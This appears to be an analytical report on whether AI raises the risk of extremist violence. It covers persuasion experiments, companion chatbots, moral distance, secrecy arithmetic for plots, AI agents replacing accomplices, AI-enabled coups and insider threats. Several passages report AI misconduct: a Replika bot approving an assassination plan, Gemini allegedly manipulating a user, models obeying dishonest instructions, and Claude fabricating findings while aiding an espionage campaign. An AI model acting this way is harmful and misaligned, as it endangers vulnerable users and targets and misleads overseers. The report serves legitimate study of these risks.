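None of this rules out an effect on violence, because the experiments are far too small to detect one. On the yes-or-no question, the standard error for discreet persuasion was 1.36 percentage points, more than ten times the 0.1-point rise that would have added a third to the number of American jihadist plotters. Experiments of this size can rule out a chatbot converting large numbers of people, but not a few in every ten thousand. An experiment that could settle the matter would be unethical, since it would mean trying to make people violent.

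Chatbots can also weaken extreme beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of their own open conversation about basic income. Other experiments have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the result depends on who sets up the conversation and why. Like propagandists, people using chatbots against extremism must also reach their audience, and the most committed believers may be the least willing to talk to a system designed to change their minds. Even if their beliefs softened, the effect on violence would be as uncertain as it is when chatbots make beliefs more extreme.

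### Chatbots as companions

On Christmas morning in 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, walked through the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month messaging Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. Baele writes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter on extremism and AI, that these conversations played a role in Chail's resolve.

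*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) shows that the chatbot did not give Chail the idea of killing the Queen. He conceived the plan early in 2021 and applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika only on 2 December. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the time he reached Windsor, but that the idea came before the illness.

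The chatbot may still have strengthened his intention. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the prosecution told the court that when Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied "that's very wise". A psychiatrist who treated him thought that being lonely, depressed and suicidal would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed with much of that diagnosis but also thought the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. Chail himself said that the prospect of being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. But he had also been seeing and hearing other figures since childhood, and he said they encouraged him too, so nobody can separate the chatbot's influence from theirs.

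The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December, after Chail wrote that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and realised that he was not a killer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. ITV News' *Man who took crossbow onto Windsor Castle grounds to 'kill Queen' jailed* (2023) reports a sentence of nine years in custody and a further five on licence.

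Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. A human friend might have argued with him or called the police. He could confide in the app without that risk, though some of the risk returns when a company reports threats, as OpenAI did in the Florida case.

A US lawsuit makes a stronger claim about a chatbot's influence. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who had killed himself, sued Google for wrongful death. The suit alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini guided Gavalas on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (Fortune, 2026). The complaint, quoted in the Miami Herald, alleges that Gemini persuaded him that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they loved each other, and that its freedom depended on a war he was to lead. According to the complaint, Gavalas drove to a location near the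 airport, gave up when a truck he expected did not arrive, and died a few days later. These are allegations, not court findings. If they are accurate, the chatbot supplied both the motive and the plan, whereas Chail had both before he opened the app.

Neither man belonged to a group, and neither hurt anyone else. Chatbots may also have affected other people in a similar mental state. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, and over 30 described crises linked to chatbots, such as psychotic episodes or suicidal thoughts. One had assessed two people accused of violent felonies after chatbots reinforced their delusions. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of them would have become psychotic or violent anyway. The cases make it plausible that a chatbot that approves of whatever it is told can push a disturbed and isolated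 person closer to violence. They provide little evidence about trained or well-organised attackers, who have colleagues to encourage them.

### Handing the deed to a machine

People may find it easier to do wrong when someone or something else carries out the act, an effect often called moral distance. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tasks that gave people an incentive to cheat. Participants had a machine do the task for them, and depending on the version, they told it what to do, trained it on examples or set it a general goal. The preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that requests for cheating increased when people could get the machine to cheat without telling it to, whether they chose to delegate or had to.

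Participants also gave instructions in ordinary language, either to a language model or to another person. They did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans. The larger difference was that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A prohibition written for the specific task reduced this obedience but usually did not eliminate it. Such obedience matters more to an attacker who cannot find accomplices than to one who is reluctant to attack. The result relevant to willingness is that people asked for more dishonesty when they could do so without stating it outright.

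There are reasons to doubt that this applies to violence. Cheating in an experiment is a minor wrong that injures nobody, while Busher and colleagues' work on violent movements suggests that few groups will go as far as killing. The effect also depended on vague instructions. Someone who tells a machine to earn as much as possible can hope that it will do so honestly, but it is hard to order an attack on people and still hope that nobody will get hurt. Some attackers also don't want distance from the violence. Chail expected to die at the castle, and he sent a video of himself with the crossbow to about thirty people. For someone who wants martyrdom, revenge in person or the admiration of an online community, having a machine carry out the attack would defeat the purpose.

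Moral distance seems more likely to matter for harm done through computer networks, where an operator can set a goal, let an AI agent work out the steps and never see the people affected. A hacker or an intelligence officer might authorise an agent to do something they would hesitate to do themselves. This is a guess based on experiments on cheating, and Köbis and colleagues did not test it.

### Radicalisation as a social process

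Many terrorism researchers doubt that anyone can automate radicalisation, because people often join violent groups for love or company and seldom become violent through messages alone. Media research also gives reason for doubt, since it finds that people ignore most of what they see and interpret the rest according to what they and those around them already believe. Better propaganda also has to compete for attention with everything else that AI now produces, including material made to counter extremism. Baele describes extremists' use of generative AI so far as "sporadic and disjointed".

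The same chapter also presents the opposite case, that AI can imitate the social surroundings as well as the message. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with many far-right users. He then used a bot to add tens of thousands of posts to the board, and its human users took a long time to work out what was happening. In principle, an isolated person could find a community that seems to agree with them but is mostly software. The episode shows that such a community can pass as real, but it doesn't show that the posts made anyone more extreme.

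So the social argument is convincing about propaganda but less convincing about companion chatbots, because they imitate companionship. Chail's case suggests that this imitation can matter to someone very lonely. But the chatbot did not bring him into a movement or give him comrades he would have been ashamed to let down.

Using AI may also damage a movement's reputation. In VOX-Pol's *AI Extremism* (2024), Stéphane Baele and Lewys Brace argue that whether extremists adopt a technology depends on their group's values as well as practical advantages and drawbacks. They identify two risks in AI-made propaganda. Supporters may think less of a movement that relies on a machine ("legitimacy hazard"), or they may find the material or its makers inauthentic ("authenticity depletion"). The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Both should be most serious for jihadists, whose claims rest on scripture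 and recognised religious authorities.

Jihadists do use AI, though. Baele's chapter describes Islamic State supporters using it to transcribe and translate statements, and al-Qaeda's propagandists using it to make fake news videos. Perhaps these uses do the groups little harm because the authority still belongs to a human leader. A machine that translates a leader's speech threatens that authority less than one that composes a religious ruling.

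Supporters can object only if they know that AI was involved. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele and colleagues (2024) showed experts AI-generated imitations of paragraphs from ISIS magazines and of posts from forums for "incels", men who resent women for rejecting them. The experts rated the texts highly credible and had trouble telling that they were fake. Even when people know, they may not care. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. During riots in Dublin, far-right groups spread plainly artificial pictures of muscular Irishmen protesting. The loss of legitimacy is therefore a plausible restraint on movements with strict ideas about who may speak for them, but probably a weak one on loose online subcultures.

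### Anger at AI itself

AI could also make people more willing to attack by giving them new reasons for anger, even if they never use it themselves. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Investigators say they found writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a local data centre reported that someone had fired 13 shots into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

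New technologies have provoked violence before. In 1811 the Luddites, English textile workers whose livelihoods were threatened by machinery, destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in three months. Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski killed three people with bombs in a campaign against the technological order. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, distinguishes anger over lost work and inequality, anger over lost meaning and identity, and fear that technology threatens humanity itself. AI could provoke all three quickly, because jobs may disappear faster than governments can write rules or organise retraining. When an automated system refuses someone a benefit or replaces them at work, they may be unable to identify anyone who made the decision, and may direct their anger at whoever is most visible.

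Like every other explanation of political violence, this argument is weakened by how few people with a grievance become violent. Hundreds of millions of people have reason to be uneasy about AI, but only a handful have been accused of attacking anyone over it. After an American health insurance executive was killed in December 2024, 41% of US voters aged 18 to 29 told pollsters that the killing was at least somewhat acceptable, but nowhere near a matching number of attacks has followed. New grievances may change whom attackers choose more than they increase the number of attackers, since someone already drawn to violence could choose an AI company instead of another target.

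Safeguards on chatbots would do nothing about this source of violence. Most of the anger is also legitimate political dissent, and a government that treated critics of AI as potential extremists might convince some of them that peaceful opposition is useless. Attacks on machinery seem to have declined in the decades when Britain introduced regulation and welfare, though historians disagree about how to interpret the record.

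## Why is it hard to organise an attack in secret, and can AI agents replace accomplices?

An attack too big for one person needs accomplices, and every accomplice has to know something about the plan. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that violent groups can never fully escape the trade-off between security and control, because most ways of supervising people make a group easier to find. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro (2013) finds this conflict in groups from the 1880s onwards. AI agents matter here because they can do some of an accomplice's work without anyone having to recruit them.

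### Why leaders supervise, and why supervision exposes them

Leaders of violent groups, like leaders of any organisation, delegate planning, fundraising and recruiting. Marone (2014) explains in a review of the book that this would cause no trouble if everyone were fully committed and had the same information. In practice, members often want something different from their leaders, and secrecy makes it easy for them to do as they like.

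An earlier paper, *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008), gives three reasons for the difference. First, people who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. A former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a Protestant paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that its leaders left some "very heinous and counterproductive" acts unpunished for fear of losing members' support. Second, operatives know less than their leaders about the political effects of an attack. Third, people who live underground, in contact only with each other, can lose sight of the original aim and come to value action for its own sake.

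Members also quarrel over money. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander wrote to one of its explosives experts to complain about a family trip to Egypt. The expert had received 75,000 rupees for tickets, booked seats for 40,000 and kept the difference.

Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, explain why a covert group, unlike an ordinary employer, finds it difficult to watch unreliable members more closely or dismiss them. Luck plays a large part in any single attack, so a leader who sees one fail cannot tell whether the operative was dishonest, lazy or unlucky. To judge operatives fairly, a leader needs a record of their performance over time. Leaders also cannot easily replace poor performers, because few people are willing to join and any recruit might be an informer. And since leaders are likely to die or go to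 prison, the group loses what they knew about its members unless somebody has passed it on.

Groups keep written records, which their enemies can find and use. In November 1986 French police seized a large store of documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA at a chair factory, and the French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of damaging raids. ETA went on keeping records. When French police caught one of its top leaders the next year, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

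Shapiro's 2008 paper presents a simple model of the problem. Let $\theta$ be the target that would best serve the leader's political aim. The leader knows $\theta$ but the operative does not, and the operative would rather attack $\theta - d$, where $d$ measures how far the two disagree. The leader can send a message about $\theta$, but this makes discovery more likely and so lowers the attack's chance of success. Even if the operative is perfectly loyal and $d$ is zero, the leader faces this security-control trade-off whenever the operative needs guidance. Disagreement makes things worse because it gives the operative reason to doubt what the leader says.

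To find out how common these problems are, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by former members of terrorist groups. In 57, the writer described serious conflicts between what leaders wanted and what members did. Only 25 mentioned record-keeping or other monitoring that could have helped the authorities. That is probably an undercount, since people who buy these memoirs do not want to read about administration. Still, the memoirs are much better evidence that groups have trouble controlling their members than that most groups respond by monitoring them.

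### Paperwork in al-Qaeda in Iraq

The most detailed case comes from files that coalition forces captured in an October 2007 raid near Sinjar, Iraq, close to the Syrian border. The files belonged to a branch of the Islamic State of Iraq, which had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq and later became ISIS. Shapiro and Siegel studied 109 of the documents, including 44 pledges signed by fighters and 43 reports on staff, equipment and money. The branch kept registers that listed each new arrival's name, a date and whether the person had come to fight or to die in a suicide attack. For fighters who left, it recorded the reason and who had agreed to the departure.

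These papers were dangerous for a group whose enemy had huge resources for exploiting captured documents. Its leaders had two reasons to accept the danger. Most of the fighters were foreigners who had travelled far for the chance to kill and die, and were likely to want more violence than suited the leadership. The group was also losing the support of local people. As early as 2004, Al-Qaeda in Iraq had publicly disowned looters who acted in its name, and relations with locals in western Iraq worsened from the summer of 2006. A cell in Ramadi was told by letter to stop killing people indiscriminately, because otherwise "people will start fighting us in the streets".

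The leaders therefore demanded two signatures for every payment, one for receiving the money and one to show how the recipient had spent it. They also ordered an inventory of all property. They knew that keeping records was risky, because one memo told local commanders to send in their information every week and keep none of it.

The group's paperwork grew anyway. A financial report from late 2006 covers about two months and groups spending under broad headings such as guest houses and salaries, while one from early 2007 covers fifteen days and lists every payment with its recipient and purpose. In May 2007 the group's media office asked units to have all their soldiers fill in an application form, and offered to help any unit that could not make enough copies, but by October the coalition had the files.

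Shapiro and Siegel point out that the documents are not a random sample, so this branch may have kept unusually detailed records. The group also kept some records to show the public that it handled money honestly. But its leaders repeatedly and knowingly chose control over secrecy, as Shapiro's theory predicts for a group that has unruly members and must avoid alienating the population.

Northern Ireland fits the theory less well. Marone points to Shapiro's account of the Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group, which reorganised between 1976 and 1979 and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro admits that this seems to contradict the theory, but replies that the IRA had adopted new "organizational technology" of a kind rare in terrorism. Marone asks what counts as such a technology and whether it is really so rare. If groups can sometimes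 weaken the trade-off by reorganising, AI might weaken it too.

The 9/11 attacks are another apparent counterexample, since al-Qaeda managed a large operation without losing control or being found out in time. According to McGahan (2015), in *Book Review*, Shapiro treats them as an exception that depended on the group's haven in Afghanistan. He thinks groups without such a haven cannot carry out attacks on that scale.

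### Looser networks and their costs

A group could try to escape the dilemma by having no central leaders. After 9/11, many analysts believed loose networks were harder for governments to fight than organisations with a chain of command. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones disputed this in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008), using examples from the history of terrorism, insurgency and organised crime.

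One of their examples is the Quebec Liberation Front, a set of separatist cells of friends and relatives. In October 1970 one cell kidnapped a British diplomat. Another, which seems to have known little about the plan, kidnapped Quebec's labour minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell then announced that the movement would free both men if the authorities met two of its demands, while the second insisted on all of them. Laporte's captors killed him, and the movement lost its public support. The cells had failed to tell each other what they were doing, though they were not feuding.

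Loose networks also struggle to grow. They have no courts or managers to settle disputes, so members rely on trust and mostly recruit people they already know. In one sample of Italian Red Brigades members, 70% had a friend in the group before they joined. In a sample of jihadists, at least 75% had earlier ties of family or friendship. Italian left-wing groups that let local leaders recruit more freely in the 1970s took in many state infiltrators, and the Red Brigades responded by tightening central control.

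Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones accept that centralised groups also have feuds, and they did not choose their cases at random. But they picked famous networks that had achieved some success, where the advantages of a loose structure should have been easiest to see.

Criminologists describe a similar choice between efficiency and security. Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit wrote in 2007 that members of a criminal network who communicate freely can work quickly and on a large scale, but the police can discover each link between them. They contrasted drug traffickers, who need steady deals to earn a living, with terrorists, who can wait for months and so can give more weight to security. Manzi and Calderoni note in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026) that later research has not consistently supported this contrast.

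Attacks may be hard to organise in secret partly because terrorists cannot wait indefinitely. *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks* (McMillan, Felmlee and Braines, 2020) examined the networks behind eleven Islamist attacks and found that members became more connected as the year of the attack approached. The links fell away afterwards, when the police broke up the networks. A plot may therefore be easiest to detect shortly before the attack.

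Manzi and Calderoni tested the trade-off between efficiency and security by simulating a drug-trafficking organisation over five years, using details from a police investigation in Naples. Versions that favoured efficiency did better when there were few arrests, while those that favoured security were more likely to survive many. The model is based on a single case and concerns drug traffickers rather than terrorists. Still, it suggests that policing has an effect even when it catches nobody, because a group that expects many arrests has to stay smaller and work more slowly.

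### Lone attackers who told someone

Someone who works alone has no members to supervise and no accomplices who might talk, but lone attackers often give themselves away. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone attacks. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (2021) reports that in 79% of these cases, other people knew about the person's extremist beliefs. In 64%, family and friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58%, somebody knew specific details of the preparations.

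European research points the same way. RUSI (2016), a British defence and security institute, found that the 120 lone actors in its database had often announced their intention to attack. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2017) studied 55 lone actors in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* and found that most were poor at keeping secrets and revealed their motives or abilities months or even years beforehand.

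The 2021 study looked at whom such people tell, using 31 ISIS-inspired cases from the United States, drawn mainly from court records. These people tended to voice general support for ISIS in public and online, but they more often shared their intentions and plans by word of mouth with someone they believed was a fellow sympathiser. Some of the people they confided in were undercover FBI agents.

These percentages probably overstate how often lone attackers talk, because the samples include people the police caught during planning, and talking is one of the ways to get caught. A friend's knowledge also doesn't stop an attack unless the friend takes it seriously and reports it. Even so, the figures show that having no accomplices does not make a plot secret. People confide in others because they want approval, company or attention, and they may keep doing so no matter how much of the work AI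 can take over. Some will confide in the AI instead, as the man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle did.

### The arithmetic of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes has tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, was interested in conspiracy theories such as the faked moon landings, and wanted to show that plots of that size would soon have come to light. His model gives the probability $L$ that at least one person has exposed a secret after $t$ years:

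$$L = 1 - e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^{N}\right)}$$

If $N$ people know a secret and each has a chance $p$ of giving it away in a year, by accident or on purpose, then the chance that at least one of them does so that year is $1-(1-p)^N$. This chance rises with every person added, which is why large conspiracies fail in the model even when each member is very discreet.

To estimate $p$, Grimes used three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest estimate, a conspiracy of about 2,500 people would have at most a 5% chance of exposure within five years.

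These data are weak, as Grimes largely acknowledges. He did not know how many people were in on each secret, so he counted whole workforces, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. This makes his estimate of $p$ too low. In the FBI case he used 500 people, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead raises the estimate from 0.02% a year to about 0.4%. His choice of cases also biases the estimate upwards, because all three secrets came out and he included none that people kept.

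The estimates are even less useful for terrorist plots. At 4 in a million, a ten-person plot would almost never leak, but American police have disrupted more than half of recent jihadist plots and attacks. Grimes left out discovery by outsiders, and detectives were not hunting for the people in his examples. The model also assumes that leaks are independent, as *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* restates, but one arrested member of a terrorist group may name all the others.

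What survives is the general shape of the result, which an invented example makes easier to see. Suppose that each member of a group has a 5% chance of exposing the plan in a year. Nobody has measured this number for any real group. Ten members then keep the secret for the year with a probability of

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

and three members with a probability of $0.95^{3} \approx 0.86$. (Grimes's formula gives 67% and 87%, because it treats the yearly chance of a leak as a continuous rate.) If software could do the work of the other seven, the chance of exposure would fall from 40% to 14%.

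This is the simplest reason to think AI agents could weaken the limit set by secrecy, but it depends on several assumptions. The three people who remain might be the ones most likely to talk. They might also be less capable or more reckless without colleagues to argue with. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the software itself reveals something.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

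The best evidence on what happens when software does the work of a group's members comes from the Chinese state-sponsored hacking operation of September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work of breaking into networks and sorting through what it found there. At its busiest, it made several requests a second, far faster than people could have worked. The targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

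People made the important decisions. They chose the targets, approved moving from examining a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. This took them little time; in one stage, for example, the human operator worked for two to ten minutes and Claude for one to four hours. Only three months earlier, Anthropic had identified a criminal hacking case in which people still directed the operation throughout.

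Like some human employees, Claude also exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it told them. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The hackers therefore had a version of the problem that Shapiro describes. An AI agent's reports can be wrong, and somebody has to find the errors, even though the agent won't steal travel money or seek revenge on a rival. Supervising an agent is much easier than supervising a person, because there is no meeting to arrange and no one who might defect, but it still creates records. Claude wrote detailed notes on every stage of the campaign, which let one operator take over from another, much as the registers at Sinjar let managers keep track of fighters. All of the work also passed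 through the systems of a company that wanted to stop it.

It is harder to say whether the campaign needed fewer people than an ordinary one. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not the people who built the system that ran the operation or those who used the results. There are signs that the hackers passed their access on to other teams. A well-funded state group may have kept all its staff and attacked more targets. Anthropic argues that agents can now do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers, and that smaller and less skilled groups could mount large attacks. The campaign provides no direct evidence about less skilled groups, because the group behind it was professional.

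### Cooperation as a check on power

Besides talking too much, accomplices can refuse to go on. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar centre their argument on this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about people who might use AI to seize control of a country. In the past, anyone attempting this needed the cooperation of many others, above all soldiers and officials, who could disobey, resign or warn somebody. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a small group controlling the systems would no longer need their consent.

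They see three main dangers. Leaders might replace human staff, who owe some loyalty to the law, with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

The need for cooperation has never been a perfect safeguard. Many coups have succeeded because a small part of the army acted and the rest stood aside. The argument also depends on machines being able to replace soldiers and police as well as office workers, which they can't yet do. But they wouldn't have to replace everyone. If a plan that once needed thousands of willing people needed only dozens, it would be much easier to find enough of them and to leave out anyone likely to object.

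Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about heads of government, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies, whose position is very different from a terrorist cell's, but part of their reasoning applies to both. Saajid Badat had an al-Qaeda bomb and decided not to use it, and Busher and colleagues found members of violent movements arguing for restraint from within. A group that replaced such people with software would lose their doubts along with their labour. In cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues, machines obeyed fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did, which suggests that software would raise fewer objections. However, AI companies train their models to refuse requests for serious harm.

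### What software cannot do for a plotter

Attackers still need people for physical work, such as buying materials, moving them and being present at the target. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI agents are weakest in the physical world. When al-Qaeda struggled to find enough hijackers for 9/11, it lacked people who could enter the United States and were prepared to die there, and more help with office work would not have solved that. Winning over an employee inside the target is a separate problem. Agents can replace accomplices most fully in hacking, where nearly all the work happens on computers.

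Mistakes limit AI agents less than they did in September 2025, because models have improved a great deal. They still matter more to a group planning a single large attack than to a spy, who can discard an agent's false report and try again. The group cannot always retry, so it has more reason to keep people involved who can judge whether the agents' work is sound, and each of those people has to know enough about the plan to do so.

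The third difficulty is that the company providing the AI can refuse a request, record it and report the person who made it. In the espionage case, Claude's refusals did not prevent the campaign from starting, but its scale and persistence eventually exposed it. Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended, banned accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and shared what it knew with the authorities. The company now tracks many such users. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report under the code names of 37 groups.

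The invented example can take account of this. Suppose again that software does the work of seven members out of ten, and let $q$ be the chance that the provider notices the plot and exposes it within the year. The secret now survives with probability

$$0.95^{3} \times (1-q)$$

With $q$ at 30%, this comes to 60%, the same as for the original ten people. The smaller group is better hidden than the larger one when $q$ is below 30%, and less well hidden when it is above. This threshold is made up, like the 5%, but the example shows that whether AI makes plots safer for the plotters depends heavily on how closely providers watch and how they respond to what they see.

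Nobody outside the companies knows the value of $q$, and the companies may not know it either. Providers publish only cases they noticed, and some others come to light only through the police and the courts, as the Windsor Castle intruder's conversations with his chatbot did. A provider is more dangerous to a plotter than a friend is because it has no loyalty to him, but it has hundreds of millions of users and sees only what they type. The man in Florida who threatened his former girlfriend made himself easy to notice. Work that resembles ordinary business is harder to recognise as part of a plot, and the espionage group made some progress before Anthropic detected it.

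An outside provider cannot restrain a government or AI company whose own leaders are the plotters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want safeguards that do not depend on any single organisation's good faith. They call for firm rules against AI systems helping with coups, independent checks of those systems for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several bodies that can monitor one another.

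## How much do attackers depend on insiders, and does AI make insiders easier to obtain?

Software can replace an accomplice who does office work, but not one whose job gives them physical access to the target. The better a target's guards and locks are, the more an attacker gains from an accomplice who is already past them. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) report that insiders carried out or helped with every nuclear material theft whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, the material disappeared without anyone noticing, which Bunn and Sagan take as a sign that insiders stole it too.

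Insiders have also sabotaged nuclear sites. In 1982, an insider working with the African National Congress set off explosives at South Africa's Koeberg plant before it began operating, apparently to send a message rather than to spread radioactivity. In August 2014, an insider sabotaged Belgium's Doel 4 reactor. No radioactive material escaped, but the damage was costly, and investigators never identified the saboteur.

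Insiders also threaten other guarded targets. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, a few months after she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Both were Sikhs, and officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, so hiring more guards does not always make a place safer.

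### Why insiders are hard to find

Few people have access to a well-protected target, employers screen them, and hardly any would help an attacker. Someone looking for help also has to reveal at least part of a plan to a person who may report it, as the French extremist who tried to buy weapons in Ukraine discovered. Suppose that a share $w$ of the employees would help and a share $r$ would go to the authorities. If an attacker asked employees at random until one of them did one or the other, the chance of finding a helper first would be

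$$\frac{w}{w+r}$$

If one employee in a thousand would help an attacker and half of all employees would report the request, an attacker who asks at random has about a 0.2% chance of finding a willing employee before being reported. These numbers are invented, and real attackers don't ask at random, but the calculation shows why willing insiders are of little use to an attacker who can't tell which employees they are. It also shows that making approaches easier would not improve the odds of any one search. A foreign intelligence service can survive a failed approach more easily than a terrorist cell can, because its officers are often out of reach of the police.

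Terrorist groups have tried to get this kind of help. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes repeated attempts by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, to hire Russian nuclear scientists in the 1990s, and alleged attempts by al-Qaeda to recruit insiders. Neither group succeeded, although Aum had money and both had members who were prepared to kill.

The study concludes that terrorists could not carry out a nuclear attack without a state's complicity or failure, because states hold almost all nuclear weapons, the material to make them and the expertise to design them. Theft by an insider is one way a state's controls can fail. In 1992 a trusted, long-serving worker at a Russian plant stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, which Bunn and Sagan say might have been enough for a bomb.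 Russia's security service claimed credit for stopping them. Even if they had succeeded, someone would have needed to get the uranium to a group that could build a weapon.

Security planners may underestimate the risk of insiders working together. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold nuclear material, none rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible, but these conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in the database that Bunn and Sagan use.

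### The 2001 anthrax letters

An attacker who is also an insider does not have to recruit one. According to investigators, this was true of the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17. When the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, it announced that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

Ivins worked at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases. A 2008 official statement reproduced on the law blog beSpacific calls him a long-time anthrax researcher. The FBI files collected in *The Anthrax Files* (Rockwood, 2011) include a 1997 record that lists Ivins as custodian of the flask of anthrax on which investigators later focused. If they were right, he had the material, the skill, an everyday reason to be in the laboratory and no accomplice who could give him away, so the only remaining limit was his willingness to carry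 out the attack. AI advice would have helped such a person little, because he already knew more about anthrax than almost anyone.

No court has tested this account, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could file charges. A National Academies committee that reviewed the laboratory evidence stressed that the strength of the link between the letters and the flask was hard to quantify. It also examined a dispute over a sample Ivins had submitted. The case is therefore good evidence that investigators considered an insider the best explanation, but weaker evidence about what an insider can do alone.

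### Most known spies volunteered

Intelligence services have spent decades looking for insiders, so known spies are the best evidence of where insiders come from. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for a US Defense Department research centre, Herbig (2017) examined 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. The percentages below are grouped by when the offences began. The first three rows exclude two people because the study does not record who took the first step.

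| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Recruited by friends or family | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Succeeded in passing information | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Since 1990, then, foreign services have themselves recruited only about a quarter of the spies. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* similarly reports that about 75% of Americans with security clearances who were arrested over a twenty-year period had volunteered or been brought in by a close friend who had. The two counts probably share many cases, so neither independently confirms the other.

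When an insider volunteers, the recruiter no longer has to find a willing person, but the volunteer has to find a real foreign officer and cannot easily tell one from an American posing as one. In 2011 Brian Scott Orr, a computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, lost his access to classified work. He retired and took with him sensitive material about the network that controls military satellites. He later sold it for $5,000 to a man who he believed represented China but who worked for the FBI, and he went to prison for 37 months.

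Such operations may distort the statistics because they catch volunteers, while a professional service may hide its recruits better. The true share of recruits could therefore be higher than a quarter, but it would have to be much higher to change the overall conclusion.

Money was the most common motive for those who began spying after 1990, but it applied to only 28% of them, down from 45% in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came next at 22%, followed by disgruntlement and a wish to please someone. Recognition became a more common motive than before. In all, 68% received no payment, including some who had hoped for money but were caught first. Motives are often mixed. An official review of Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst convicted in 2001 of spying for Russia, listed low self-esteem, a wish to show intellectual superiority, a lifelong fascination with espionage, money, and a belief that he could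 get away with it.

Trouble at work has a clearer role in sabotage. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. If employers use AI to cut jobs, more people will experience such events. Almost all of them will do nothing harmful, so such an event is a poor predictor of sabotage, even though it helps explain past cases.

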